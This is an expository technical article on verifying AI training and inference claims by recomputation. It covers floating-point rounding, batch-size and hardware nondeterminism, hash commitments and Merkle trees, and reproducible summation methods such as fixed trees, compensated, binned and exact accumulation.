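# Deterministic computation as a basis for verifying claims about AI training and inference

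## Checking a computation by running it again

Recomputation is a way to check a claim about what a computer did by running the same program on the same inputs again and comparing the new result with the claimed one. Researchers have proposed it for artificial intelligence because the people who depend on an AI system seldom control the machines that run it. A customer who pays a cloud service to run a large language model sees only the text that comes back. The service could save money by running a smaller model or, if it was paid to train a new one, by stopping the training early. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) mention both shortcuts in *Hawkeye* and point out that clients have to trust the service not to take them. Regulators face the same problem, and so would governments that signed an agreement to limit AI development.

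Checking a computation by running it again is trivial in much of computing. It is harder for AI because the hardware rounds almost every number it computes, and the rounding depends on details that nobody normally records. Two honest runs of the same model can therefore produce slightly different numbers, and sometimes different text. The check has to remove those differences or allow for them without also accepting fraudulent results.

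### The form of a claim

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, writes the claim being tested as f(x) = y, where f is a program, x is its entire input and y is its output. The prover ran the program and asserts the result. The verifier checks that result, here by computing f(x) again on its own hardware.

Inference means using a trained model. A language model consists of its weights, billions of numbers produced by training, and a program that uses them to assign a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. In an inference claim, x contains the weights, a prompt such as "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and a few settings, and y is the model's answer.

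In a training claim, x contains the starting weights, the training data in the exact order the run used them, and the recipe, such as how many examples go into each step and how far each step moves the weights. The final weights are y. Open-1B, a 1.61-billion-parameter model from the company Gensyn, comes with such a claim. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, released the data, the code, a checkpoint for every hundredth step and a fingerprint of the run's state at every step. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and of the working memory of the optimizer, the routine that updates the weights. Because the state at the end of one step is the input to the next, the training claim can be split into a chain of small claims. A verifier can then replay one step on one ordinary machine, whereas the original run occupied 48 GPUs for about a month.

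How much the verifier has to check depends on what kind of adversary the prover might be. Cryptographers long designed protocols for two kinds of untrustworthy party. A semi-honest party follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should from what it sees, while a malicious party may do anything. Protocols that protect against malicious parties tend to be inefficient. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, define a third kind between these two, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught. They had in mind business, political and diplomatic dealings, where getting caught damages a party's reputation.

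Aumann and Lindell's definition requires a protocol to catch any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, a number between 0 and 1 called the deterrence factor. The probability is per attempt rather than per run, because a party that cheats in only one of 100 runs can be caught at most once in those runs. In their example protocol, one party prepares two copies of a scrambled circuit and the other opens one at random to inspect it, which gives ε = 1/2. Preparing ten copies and opening nine gives ε = 9/10. A verifier can therefore choose how much deterrence it wants, and the same reasoning applies to recomputing a random sample of a prover's work. A prover that does not mind being caught may still cheat successfully, since the definition guarantees only a chance of detecting it.

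### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, a version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates the resulting rounding with decimal numbers of three significant digits. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which needs five digits, so the computer stores 1250 and drops the remaining 3.4.

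AI chips do the same in binary, often with only 16 bits per number. The common FP16 format uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits after the leading one. Its largest finite value is 65,504. The gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the values, from 1/1024 just above 1 to 32 between 32,768 and 65,504. Badash and colleagues use FP16's largest value to show how rounding affects a sum of three numbers. Let a = 65504, b = −65504 and c = 1.

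(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

a + (b + c) = 65504 + (−65504) = 0

In the second line, b + c should be −65503, but FP16 cannot represent that value. The nearest values it can represent are −65504 and −65472, so the machine rounds to −65504 and the 1 is lost before a is added. Both lines follow the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic exactly, with no malfunction. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, which means that the grouping of the terms can change the result.

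The effect grows as a sum gets longer. He added eight numbers that cancel to exactly zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. Reproducing the same bits therefore requires treating the reduction order, the order in which a program groups and adds the terms of a sum, as part of the program.

A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, has thousands of small arithmetic units and adds the numbers in a long sum in groups rather than one by one from left to right. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result is a sum of many products, often thousands. A kernel (the program for one such operation) divides the result into tiles and assigns each tile to a group of threads that work in parallel. Within a tile, tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices and sum the products, do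 the adding. On NVIDIA's A100, according to Cankaya, one tensor-core operation on 16-bit numbers adds eight products to the running total at once, and a single instruction chains two of these operations. This grouping is built into the hardware, so software cannot change it. Software sets the rest of the order, including whether one core computes a whole sum or several cores share it. For instance, five cores might each add 20 of 100 numbers before a final step adds the five subtotals. Four cores adding 25 numbers each would round at different points and could reach a different total.

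### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Comparing two copies of a model number by number means transferring billions of numbers, and it requires the prover to hand them over. Comparing hashes avoids both. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256, and always turns the same data into the same string. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the US standards agency NIST, specifies SHA-256 and several related functions. NIST calls these functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find two different messages with the same hash, or a message that produces a given hash.

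Any change to the data, however small, very probably gives a different hash that bears no resemblance to the old one. If one weight in a model changes from 1 to the next FP16 value, 1.0009765625, one bit among billions flips, and about half of the bits in the hash flip with it. Hash functions are designed this way because if small changes to the data made small changes to the hash, that would help a forger work towards a chosen target. A verifier who compares hashes therefore learns only whether the data are the same or different, and cannot tell a rounding difference in the last bit of one weight from the substitution of an entirely different model. So hashes are useful for checking a rerun only if honest reruns agree exactly. A verifier who is willing to accept small differences needs the numbers themselves, or a summary of them that preserves distance.

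Hashes also prevent a prover from changing a record later without being detected. The prover keeps the record and publishes its hash, called a commitment, when it does the work. If the verifier later asks for the record, it hashes what the prover provides and checks that the result matches the published hash. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use this sequence in a monitoring scheme for data centres. Devices on the cables between a computing cluster and the outside world hash everything that passes, and the verifier receives only the hashes. The verifier then picks some of them, and the prover must send the matching data to a secure facility that replays the computation. The prover commits before it knows which records the verifier will pick. It can still commit to a false record, so the replay is needed to detect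 false ones.

A Merkle tree combines the commitments to millions of records into one. The prover hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. The root depends on every record. To show that a particular record belongs to the tree, the prover supplies the record and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path to the root. For 1,048,576 records (2 to the power 20), the prover supplies only 20 hashes along with the record, without revealing the other records.

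If every honest rerun gives identical bytes, a verifier can check a claim by testing whether the outputs are equal. *EigenAI* (2026), a paper on a deterministic inference service, describes this test as sound and complete, meaning that it passes every true claim and fails every false one. That is correct for the claim that f(x) = y, but the test does not show that the prover actually ran f, since a smaller model may well give the same answer to an easy question. Cankaya proposes hashing some of the model's internal numbers as well as its text. One suitable choice is the last layer's output at the last token of a long passage, because almost all of the preceding arithmetic feeds into those numbers and a different model would be very unlikely to reproduce them.

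### Three grades of repeatability

"Deterministic" has several meanings in this field, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them. Three properties need separate names.

- Run-to-run determinism: the same program on the same kind of machine, with the same inputs and settings, gives the same bits every time.
- Invariance: the result stays the same when a setting that ought not to matter changes, such as the number of requests that the machine processes together.
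- Bitwise reproducibility: the same bits come out on different kinds of hardware. Donaghy and colleagues insist that this means exact equality, and that agreement to within one unit in the last place does not count.

Invariance is relative to a particular setting. Cankaya found that spreading a model's layers over one, two or four GPUs left its outputs unchanged, whereas changing the number of simultaneous requests usually altered them. Invariance and reproducibility across hardware both require run-to-run determinism, but neither implies the other. A program could return identical bits on every chip and still return different bits when the number of requests changes. Authors also use different terms. Badash and colleagues use hardware-based "non-determinism" to describe two GPU models producing different outputs, even if each produces the same output every time.

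A rerun on the same GPU tests only the first property, and AI hardware does better on this test than its reputation suggests. When He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the bit every time. Cankaya ran whole language models repeatedly in two standard inference programs, keeping the software and settings constant, and found exactly zero difference between runs, even on separate A100 cards supplied by two cloud companies. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers. Cankaya traced the differences to kernels that use atomic additions, in which many threads add to one shared total in whatever order they arrive.

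Even if the GPU and the prompt stay the same, the result can change when the machine is busier. Inference services process requests from several users together, in a batch, to use the chip more efficiently. Mathematically, each request is independent of the others, but the kernel groups its sums differently for a large batch than for a small one. Horace He multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first row of a batch of 2,048, and the two results differed by as much as 1,669. The inputs were extreme, with individual products of up to a million, and a real model shows far smaller gaps. Both results were repeatable, so the program had run-to-run determinism but lacked invariance to batch size. In Cankaya's tests, the number of neighbouring requests affected the result, but their content never did.

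The same computation may not give bitwise identical results on a different GPU model. Badash and colleagues multiplied the row (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by the column (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), for which the exact answer is 0.002. The tensor cores of an A100 return 0.0020, while those of an L40S, a newer NVIDIA chip, return 0. A verifier who reran this computation on an L40S and required identical bits would reject an honest prover who used an A100.

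Setting a language model's temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers to the same prompt. The temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at zero the program simply takes the most probable one. But the probabilities come from long sums, and when two candidates are nearly tied, a difference in the last bits can reverse their order. Every later token then builds on a different text. Horace He sent the Feynman prompt to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 responses placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". With kernels that He had rewritten to be invariant to batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

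A seed is the starting value for the generator that supplies a program's random numbers, and fixing it repeats those numbers only if the generator is also the same. Donaghy and colleagues note that one seed gives a certain sequence on an ordinary processor, another on NVIDIA's GPUs and a third on Apple's. Even on a single NVIDIA GPU, the way the program divides its work affects where each number is used. They replaced the usual generators with one that computes the random number at position i directly from the seed and i, so the result doesn't depend on the chip or on how the work is divided. In training they also had to fix the order of the data separately, because a conventional data loader deals out different batches when the number of GPUs changes. These changes do not affect how sums are rounded.

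If a program is not invariant to batch size, the batch size belongs in x. Without it, several values of y are possible and the verifier has no way to choose among them. Cankaya proposes that the prover record the batch size, a single whole number, for every pass through the model, along with the GPU model, the exact weights, the software versions and how the prover divided the model among its GPUs. When the verifier can copy this set-up, a single rerun and a test for exact equality are enough, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) also observe in *DiFR*. They expect that checks across services with mixed GPU types and custom software will still have to accept small numerical differences.

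## Why the same model gives different numbers

A verifier who wants to copy a prover's set-up has to know which parts affect the result. There are about a dozen, and Cankaya divides their effects into two kinds. In true nondeterminism, the order of additions depends on timing inside the chip, so it varies from run to run and is impractical to record. In non-invariance, the order changes only with settings that a verifier can copy, such as the batch size. A prover can therefore blame a mismatch on chance only if the computation is truly nondeterministic.

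### Racing threads and batch size

The usual explanation for varying answers is that threads finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of addition. Horace He, in the Thinking Machines article, calls this the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis and quotes a sentence from a preprint as an example. The preprint, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), is a study of unrepeatable answers that NeurIPS published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

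In the forward pass of a language model (the computation that leads from a prompt to the probabilities of the next token), races between threads rarely affect the order of addition. There are usually enough independent sums for each core to compute whole ones by itself. Where several cores have to share a sum, a final step can add their subtotals in a fixed order. A server that receives the same requests in the same batches therefore returns the same answers. But the result depends on the batch size, which varies with traffic. Users cannot see how many other people are sending requests, so both the batch size and the result are effectively random from their point of view. Horace He adds that services running on ordinary processors or on Google's TPU chips have the same problem.

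The test with 1,000 identical prompts is good evidence for this account. It produced 80 distinct answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared only 78 times. With batch-invariant kernels, in which the batch size does not affect the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. These kernels still ran on thousands of racing threads, so if races had caused a noticeable part of the variation, some of it should have remained. The test used one prompt and one model, and it did not involve training, where races matter much more. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, also concludes that the racing-threads explanation is incomplete for inference.

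### Sums that depend on timing

Atomic additions are the main source of true nondeterminism. According to Cankaya, their order of arrival depends on which threads are waiting for memory, what the caches contain and the clock speed, which can change as the chip heats up. Atomic additions therefore break all three grades of repeatability.

Atomic additions are common in the backward pass, the part of training that works out how each weight should change. *DASH* (2026), a paper on repeatable training, explains why they appear in attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to the others. Each token has a query, which the model compares with the keys of other tokens to decide how much of their values to use. In the backward pass, the correction for a key or a value is a sum over all queries, while the correction for a query is a sum over all keys. The usual kernel gives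 each core a block of keys. Each core can finish the corrections for its own keys and values, but the correction for a query needs contributions from many cores, which add them atomically.

*FoldAttention* (2026) reports that the ordinary backward kernels gave bit-identical results when rerun on at most 8% of the input shapes tested. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the manual for a widely used machine-learning library, lists four implementations of attention. All four are deterministic in the forward pass, but three are nondeterministic by default in the backward pass. A user can set PyTorch to use deterministic algorithms, but one version of that setting only prints a warning and still runs the nondeterministic kernels. Cankaya notes that some backward kernels for normalization (a step that rescales a layer's numbers) use atomic additions too, so attention is not the only source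 of nondeterminism.

Communication between GPUs can cause the same problem. When several GPUs hold parts of one sum, they have to exchange the parts and add them. If the parts are added in order of arrival, the result can vary between runs, as it can with atomic additions inside a chip. Some NVIDIA systems do this addition in the switch that connects the GPUs. Horace He notes that such additions are deterministic on Blackwell chips, and on the older Hopper chips with version 12.8 or later of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. Even with a fixed order, the result can depend on how many GPUs take part.

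Timing can also affect the result before any arithmetic starts. Many programs use autotuning, which times several kernels for the same operation and keeps the fastest. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that running the same search twice on one GPU gave a different configuration for one of nine matrix shapes. Two candidates were almost equally fast, and noise in the timing reversed their order. Two launches of a program can therefore use different kernels, which breaks run-to-run determinism even if each kernel always produces the same bits from the same input. However, a prover can record the choice of kernel, unlike the order of millions of atomic additions.

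NVIDIA's *cuBLAS* (2026), the manual for the company's main matrix library, states that a given version of the library produces identical bits on every run on GPUs with the same architecture and number of cores. This guarantee excludes the faster variants of a few routines, which use atomic additions. It also excludes programs that run several queues of work at once, because the library may then switch to a different implementation depending on the memory available. In that case, giving each queue its own working memory restores the guarantee. For Intel's processors, *Numerical Reproducibility* states that routines in the company's mathematics library may return slightly different results from run to run, and describes modes that prevent this under certain conditions.

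### Sums that depend on the batch and the number of GPUs

A matrix library contains many kernels for multiplying two matrices and chooses one according to the matrices' dimensions. The input matrix has one row for every token in the batch while a service processes prompts, but only one row per request while it generates answers. Adding a request changes the number of rows, so the library may choose a different kernel. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores. Choosing kernels this way makes results depend on batch size, but it doesn't make them vary between identical runs.

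Some differences between kernels don't change the bits of the result. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) identifies which parameters of a matrix multiplication do. In a plain kernel, the size of the output tiles affects only which threads compute which entries. Each entry has its own running total, so its bits stay the same. The bits do depend on how many products a tensor-core instruction adds before it rounds, where the kernel splits the sum, and how precisely it stores the subtotals.

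Kernels split sums to use the whole chip. If a kernel computes a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix in 128 by 128 tiles, there are only 64 tiles, enough work for 64 of an A100's 108 cores. A "split-K" kernel uses the idle cores by cutting each sum into parts (K usually denotes the length of the sum). A larger batch produces more tiles, which makes splitting unnecessary, so the same request's sums are grouped differently. NVIDIA's library adds the parts in a fixed order, which preserves run-to-run determinism. Cooper and colleagues point out that classic split-K kernels add them atomically, so their results can also differ from run to run.

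NVIDIA does not publish how its library splits each sum, but Yang and colleagues measured it. They filled a row with zeros except for a tiny number at the start and, later in the row, a large number next to its negative. If all three fall in the same part, the tiny number is rounded away when the kernel adds it to the large one. If the large pair falls in a later part, it cancels within that part and the tiny number remains in the result. By moving the pair along a sum of 576 products, they found that the library had split the sum into three parts of 192.

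AI agents now write GPU kernels, and some of these kernels introduce the same dependence on the batch. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 83 published agent-written kernels that process batches and confirmed that 19 produced different bits for the same request when the batch changed. One attention kernel uses the batch size to set how many parts it splits each request into. Its formula gives 64 parts for one long request on its own, but only 5 for each of 16 long requests in a batch. The usual tests miss this because they check only speed and approximate correctness.

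The result of attention can also depend on how the service divides up a single request. Services often store results for text they have already processed, and may read a long prompt in several pieces. Horace He gives the example of a kernel that handles 32 tokens at a time when 80 tokens are in storage and 48 are new. The kernel needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones if it processes them separately, but only four blocks if it processes all 128 together. The two methods group the additions differently, so the same prompt can produce different bits depending on what the service had stored. Cankaya notes that if a service reads some prompts while writing answers to others in the same pass, the prover must record not only the batch size but also what stage each request had reached and how long it was.

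Large models often need tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices across several GPUs. When a sum is split this way, each GPU adds up its share and the group then combines the subtotals. Two GPUs round at different points than four do, so the result can change with the number of GPUs. Assigning whole layers to different GPUs avoids this, because the GPUs only pass finished results to each other.

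### Software versions and chip designs

A software update can change the kernels in a library or the rules for choosing among them. Cankaya compared A100s running CUDA 12.8 and 12.9 and found identical bits in all 29 layers sampled. But between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1, the hidden states of a Qwen 2.5 model (the internal numbers that pass from layer to layer) differed by 1–5% of their magnitude. The differences had accumulated through the model's layers, making them far larger than a last-bit error. Cankaya traces them to revisions in the matrix library that led it to select other kernels. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results even between individual revisions of its code. According to Yang and colleagues, a driver update alone can change results if a program ships without finished machine code and the driver has to generate it. These changes break invariance to the software version, but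 a machine that is not updated still repeats its own results.

The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can change the rounding too. Many chips have an instruction called fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds once at the end. Separate instructions round twice. For example, 1.23 × 4.56 is 5.6088. At three significant digits, separate instructions round this to 5.61, then subtract 5.60 to get 0.01. The fused instruction subtracts 5.60 from the unrounded product and gets 0.0088. Cankaya found that NVIDIA's compiler had fused a multiplication with an addition from another part of the code in a popular attention kernel. The fused instruction gives the same bits every time, so it doesn't affect run-to-run determinism. But a different compiler may not fuse the same operations, which breaks invariance and can break bitwise reproducibility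 if each chip needs its own compiled version.

Exponentials and some other functions can give different results on different chips, because the IEEE 754 standard fixes the rounding of basic arithmetic but lets chips approximate these functions. NVIDIA's GPUs calculate exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots with special circuits that rely on lookup tables. Cankaya measured results up to two units in the last place away from the correctly rounded value, where a unit is the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. The circuits are deterministic, but their tables differ between chip designs, which breaks bitwise reproducibility. Cankaya had to copy the tables exactly to emulate a GPU on an ordinary processor. The results for sines and cosines, which many models use to encode token positions, also depend on the software library.

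Programs also differ in how they handle very small numbers. Below a certain size, a floating-point format has no smaller exponent available and can represent numbers, called subnormals, only by giving up significant digits. Subnormals begin just below 0.00006 in FP16 and below about 10⁻³⁸ in the 32-bit format FP32. Some programs keep them, while others replace them with zero to save time, as NVIDIA's compiler does for FP32 under its fast-math option. The treatment is the same on every run, but it breaks invariance to compiler settings, and it breaks bitwise reproducibility when two chips treat subnormals differently.

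Chips also differ in how their tensor cores round and in which kernels their libraries use. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using identical inputs, the same software and FP32 arithmetic. The A100 and L40S gave different bits for all seven, the H100 and L40S for five, and the A100 and H100 for four. In each mismatch, 88–99% of the entries in the result differed, but by no more than about five millionths of the scale of the output.

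### Random numbers and unnoticed inputs

Random number generators matter when a model samples tokens or when training involves random choices. Their output depends on the type of chip, which breaks bitwise reproducibility. Python, the processes that load training data and the numerical library NumPy can each have their own generator, and if the programmer forgets to seed one, the program loses run-to-run determinism. A kernel can also break invariance by deriving its random numbers from the batch, a fault that Bao and colleagues' checking tool looks for.

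Sometimes the input has changed without anyone noticing. Llama 3.2's standard prompt template inserts the current date. Cooper and colleagues found that when a series of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to give different answers on different GPUs. The discrepancy disappeared when they held the date constant. Programs can also read memory before writing to it, in which case the input is whatever was already there. PyTorch's deterministic mode guards against this by filling such memory with a known value.

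### Conditions that gave identical bits

Cankaya tested which of these factors matter in practice, using unmodified inference software on rented NVIDIA GPUs with no special settings for determinism. The prompts were usually 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya compared the logarithms of the token probabilities and, where the software allowed it, some of the model's internal numbers. The difference between two runs was calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is zero only if every pair of numbers matches. To compare answers produced under different conditions, Cankaya made both runs process the same tokens, so that one changed token could not alter the ones after it.

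The difference was zero when the inputs, batch, GPU model, software versions and number of GPUs sharing each layer stayed fixed. The attention kernel, the number format of the weights and the kernel that reads them also had to stay fixed. The tests used contexts of about 120,000 tokens and covered models from several families, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

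Some quantized models, which store their weights as small integers to save memory, were the exception. A de-quantization kernel converts these integers back to floating-point numbers when the model runs. Cankaya ran a GPTQ-quantized version of Qwen 3 8B with two such kernels. Repeated runs gave identical results with the marlin kernel but different probabilities with exllama, which the software used when marlin was switched off. Exllama's source code contains atomic additions. Since the model and format stayed the same, the comparison is strong evidence that the kernel caused the variation, rather than quantization in general. A verifier could reasonably ask provers to avoid kernels whose results vary between runs, since repeatable alternatives exist.

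Changing the batch size did not always change the result. Batches of four and five sometimes gave identical numbers, and for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens the differences disappeared while the model processed the prompt. Cankaya attributes this to long prompts already making the matrix so large that the library uses the same kernel whatever the batch size. But while the model generated text, different batch sizes gave matching results less often as the text grew. A matching result therefore does not always confirm the batch size that a prover reported. Batch size was also among the weaker influences. The number format had the largest effect, followed by the attention kernel and the GPU model.

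### From the last bit to a different answer

A last-bit difference changes the generated text when it reverses the order of two nearly tied tokens. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two answers to the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

The example used BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps seven binary digits after the leading one, compared with ten in FP16 and 23 in FP32. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. For one reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, more than 90% of answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. All three settings they varied can have an effect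 without racing threads, so their measurements are compatible with Horace He's explanation, although their paper's sentence about threads contradicts it.

The paper's best-known figures come from the same reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations, and its answer length had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens. The abstract reports these as "up to 9%" variation and a 9,000-token difference, but the gap between the most distant configurations is larger. However, each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a larger set of 500 problems, the standard deviation in accuracy was only 1.04 points. The two models without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME and by about 210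 tokens or less in length, although they also had a much lower limit on answer length.

Calculating in FP32 makes flipped tokens rare, and on AIME it removed almost all the variation. This helps a researcher who wants a stable benchmark score more than it helps a verifier, because the internal numbers can still differ between runs, as they did in Cooper and colleagues' FP32 tests, and their hashes would then not match.

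In training, a difference grows even if no token changes. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a changed weight alters the next correction, which alters more weights. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a paper on image generators, cites a finding by Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen that changing one bit in a model's initial weights leads to a vastly different final model.

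*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) compared training on three older NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. The training runs diverged despite using the same software version, the same seed and PyTorch's deterministic algorithms. Models trained this way can have similar overall accuracy but make very different predictions on individual examples. Srivastava and colleagues attributed the divergence to rounding, differences in how GPUs divide up their work, and variable delays in memory. The first two are enough to explain it, since delays affect the bits only in kernels where timing determines the order of operations, and the deterministic setting is meant to exclude those. That setting provides run-to-run determinism, but a verifier with another kind of GPU needs bitwise reproducibility. Srivastava and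 colleagues achieved this by having the trainer record some of its rounding decisions for the verifier to copy.

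## Methods from scientific computing for repeatable sums

Nobody has to record rounding decisions if the sums are repeatable. Scientists who run large simulations faced this problem earlier and usually made their sums repeatable by changing how they added. Demmel, Nguyen and Ahrens note in *Cost of Floating-Point Reproducibility* (2015) that results vary because of the order of evaluation rather than rounding itself. A programmer can therefore either fix the order or use a method whose result does not depend on it.

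A short sum in decimal arithmetic with three significant digits is enough to compare the methods. The exact total of 512, 4.37, −511 and 0.286 is 5.656. Adding from left to right gives:

512 + 4.37 → 516

516 − 511 → 5

5 + 0.286 → 5.29

Moving −511 to second place gives:

512 − 511 → 1

1 + 4.37 → 5.37

5.37 + 0.286 → 5.66

The first order loses 0.37 at the first step, while the second order loses almost nothing.

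### Fixed summation trees

On parallel hardware, the usual fixed order is a tree. The kernel adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs until one total remains, which takes 20 rounds for about a million numbers. The pairs depend only on the numbers' positions, so thread timing doesn't affect the total. A different tree can give a different total. In the example, pairing neighbours gives 516 − 511, or 5, while pairing each number with the one two places along gives 1 + 4.66, or 5.66.

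Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, measured how much a fixed order slows summation on GPUs. They added about 4.2 million 64-bit numbers, either with a tree throughout or with a final step that combined the subtotals atomically. The version with the atomic final step was faster by 0.2% on NVIDIA's V100 and by 7.8% on its GH200, but on AMD's Mi250X the fastest kernel used a fixed order. Adding every number atomically took over 100 times as long on both NVIDIA chips. They concluded that there was no reason to compute a plain sum with atomic additions.

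Determinism slowed other operations much more. PyTorch's index_add function adds rows of numbers into a table at positions given by a list, so the data determine which numbers are added together. On an H100, the deterministic version took 161 microseconds, compared with 12.8 for the ordinary one. Shanmugavelu and colleagues then trained a small network to sort 2,708 scientific papers by subject, with index_add as the only source of nondeterminism. Each of a thousand runs produced a different set of weights, although all of them fitted the data about equally well. Deterministic training took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18. The same index_add took 12 microseconds on a chip from the company Groq that schedules every operation in advance, though some members of the team worked for a Groq subsidiary. These timings are for PyTorch as it was in 2024.

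The differences may also be hard to model statistically. When a kernel added every number atomically, the errors did not follow a bell curve, and Shanmugavelu and colleagues could not explain the shape of the distribution because NVIDIA does not publish how its scheduler works.

A fixed tree guarantees run-to-run determinism, but it gives bitwise reproducibility only if every chip uses the same tree and rounds each step the same way. The default sum in NVIDIA's CUB library gives the same result every time on one GPU, but NVIDIA warns that another GPU generation may give a different result, because the library can split the numbers into tiles of a different size. RepOps, the library behind Open-1B, avoids this by using one order on every chip, which makes it slower.

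The order of addition is only part of what has to match. *NORI* (2026) describes a program for simulating dark matter that produces bit-for-bit identical results on CPUs and GPUs, however many share the work. Its developers turned off the compiler options that rearrange arithmetic and tied each random number to a particular interaction. When several processors needed the same quantity, one computed it and the others copied it, because the result of a sum across processors would have depended on how many there were.

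### Compensated summation

Compensated summation keeps a second running total for the digits that rounding discards. After each addition, the program uses a few more floating-point operations to compute the rounding error exactly, then adds that error to the second total. At the end, it adds the second total to the main one. *Automatic Verification of Floating-Point Accumulation Networks* (2025) notes that Python's built-in sum function uses a version of this method for floating-point numbers.

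In the left-to-right example, the main total still ends at 5.29. The first addition contributes 0.37 to the correction and the last contributes −0.004, so the program returns 5.29 + 0.366, which rounds to 5.66. Adding in the other order also gives 5.66.

Compensation doesn't guarantee that agreement, because the correction is itself an ordinary floating-point sum. Suppose the list begins with 2,000,000 and ends with −2,000,000. Three-digit numbers of that size are 10,000 apart, so adding the four small numbers doesn't change the main total, and all four go into the correction. The correction comes to 5.29 in one order and 5.66 in the other, as before. Compensation improves accuracy and makes mismatches rarer, but a verifier who compares hashes needs a method that prevents them entirely.

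### Binned summation

*Algorithms for Efficient Reproducible Floating Point Summation*, by Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen, describes a method that rules out differences caused by the order of addition. Their ReproBLAS library implements it. The method cuts every number into slices at fixed digit positions and adds the slices from each position in a separate bin. Every slice in a bin is a whole multiple of one unit, so the additions in that bin are exact as long as the total fits in the available digits. If the format has P binary digits and each bin covers W of them, a bin can take about 2^(P − W) slices before the program has to carry the excess into the bin above.

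With two decimal digits per bin, the example needs a bin for hundreds, one for units from 0 to 99 and one for hundredths:

- 512 becomes 500 + 12.
- 4.37 becomes 4 + 0.37.
- −511 becomes −500 − 11.
- 0.286 becomes 0.28, and the program drops the remaining 0.006.

The bins add up to 0, 5 and 0.65 in any order, so the result is always 5.65. (This version cuts off the last digits for simplicity, where a real one would round them.)

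NVIDIA's CUB library now offers binned summation as a setting that guarantees identical totals on different NVIDIA GPUs. With the default of three bins, large sums on an H200 take 20–30% longer. The guarantee covers sums and similar reductions, and NVIDIA plans to extend it to other algorithms.

Binned summation keeps only the bins nearest the largest number, which limits its accuracy. If the list also includes 2,000,000 and −2,000,000, the three bins hold millions, tens of thousands and hundreds. The result is then 0 in either order, which is less accurate than the 5.29 or 5.66 that compensated summation gives, depending on the order. More bins would recover the lost digits but would take more time.

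### Exact accumulators

The mathematician Ulrich Kulisch proposed an accumulator long enough to hold a sum without rounding. It has a place for every binary digit in the number format's range, and the program adds each number at its proper position. For FP32 that means 277 places, from 2¹²⁷ down to 2⁻¹⁴⁹, with a few more for carries. Products of two FP32 numbers need 554 places. The program rounds only once, when it converts the total back to floating point.

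Computing the exact total and rounding it correctly gives the strongest guarantee of any method for adding floating-point numbers. The exact total has only one correct rounding, so a verifier can use any order, any chip and even a different exact algorithm and still get the same result. The example gives 5.66 every time, with or without the two large numbers.

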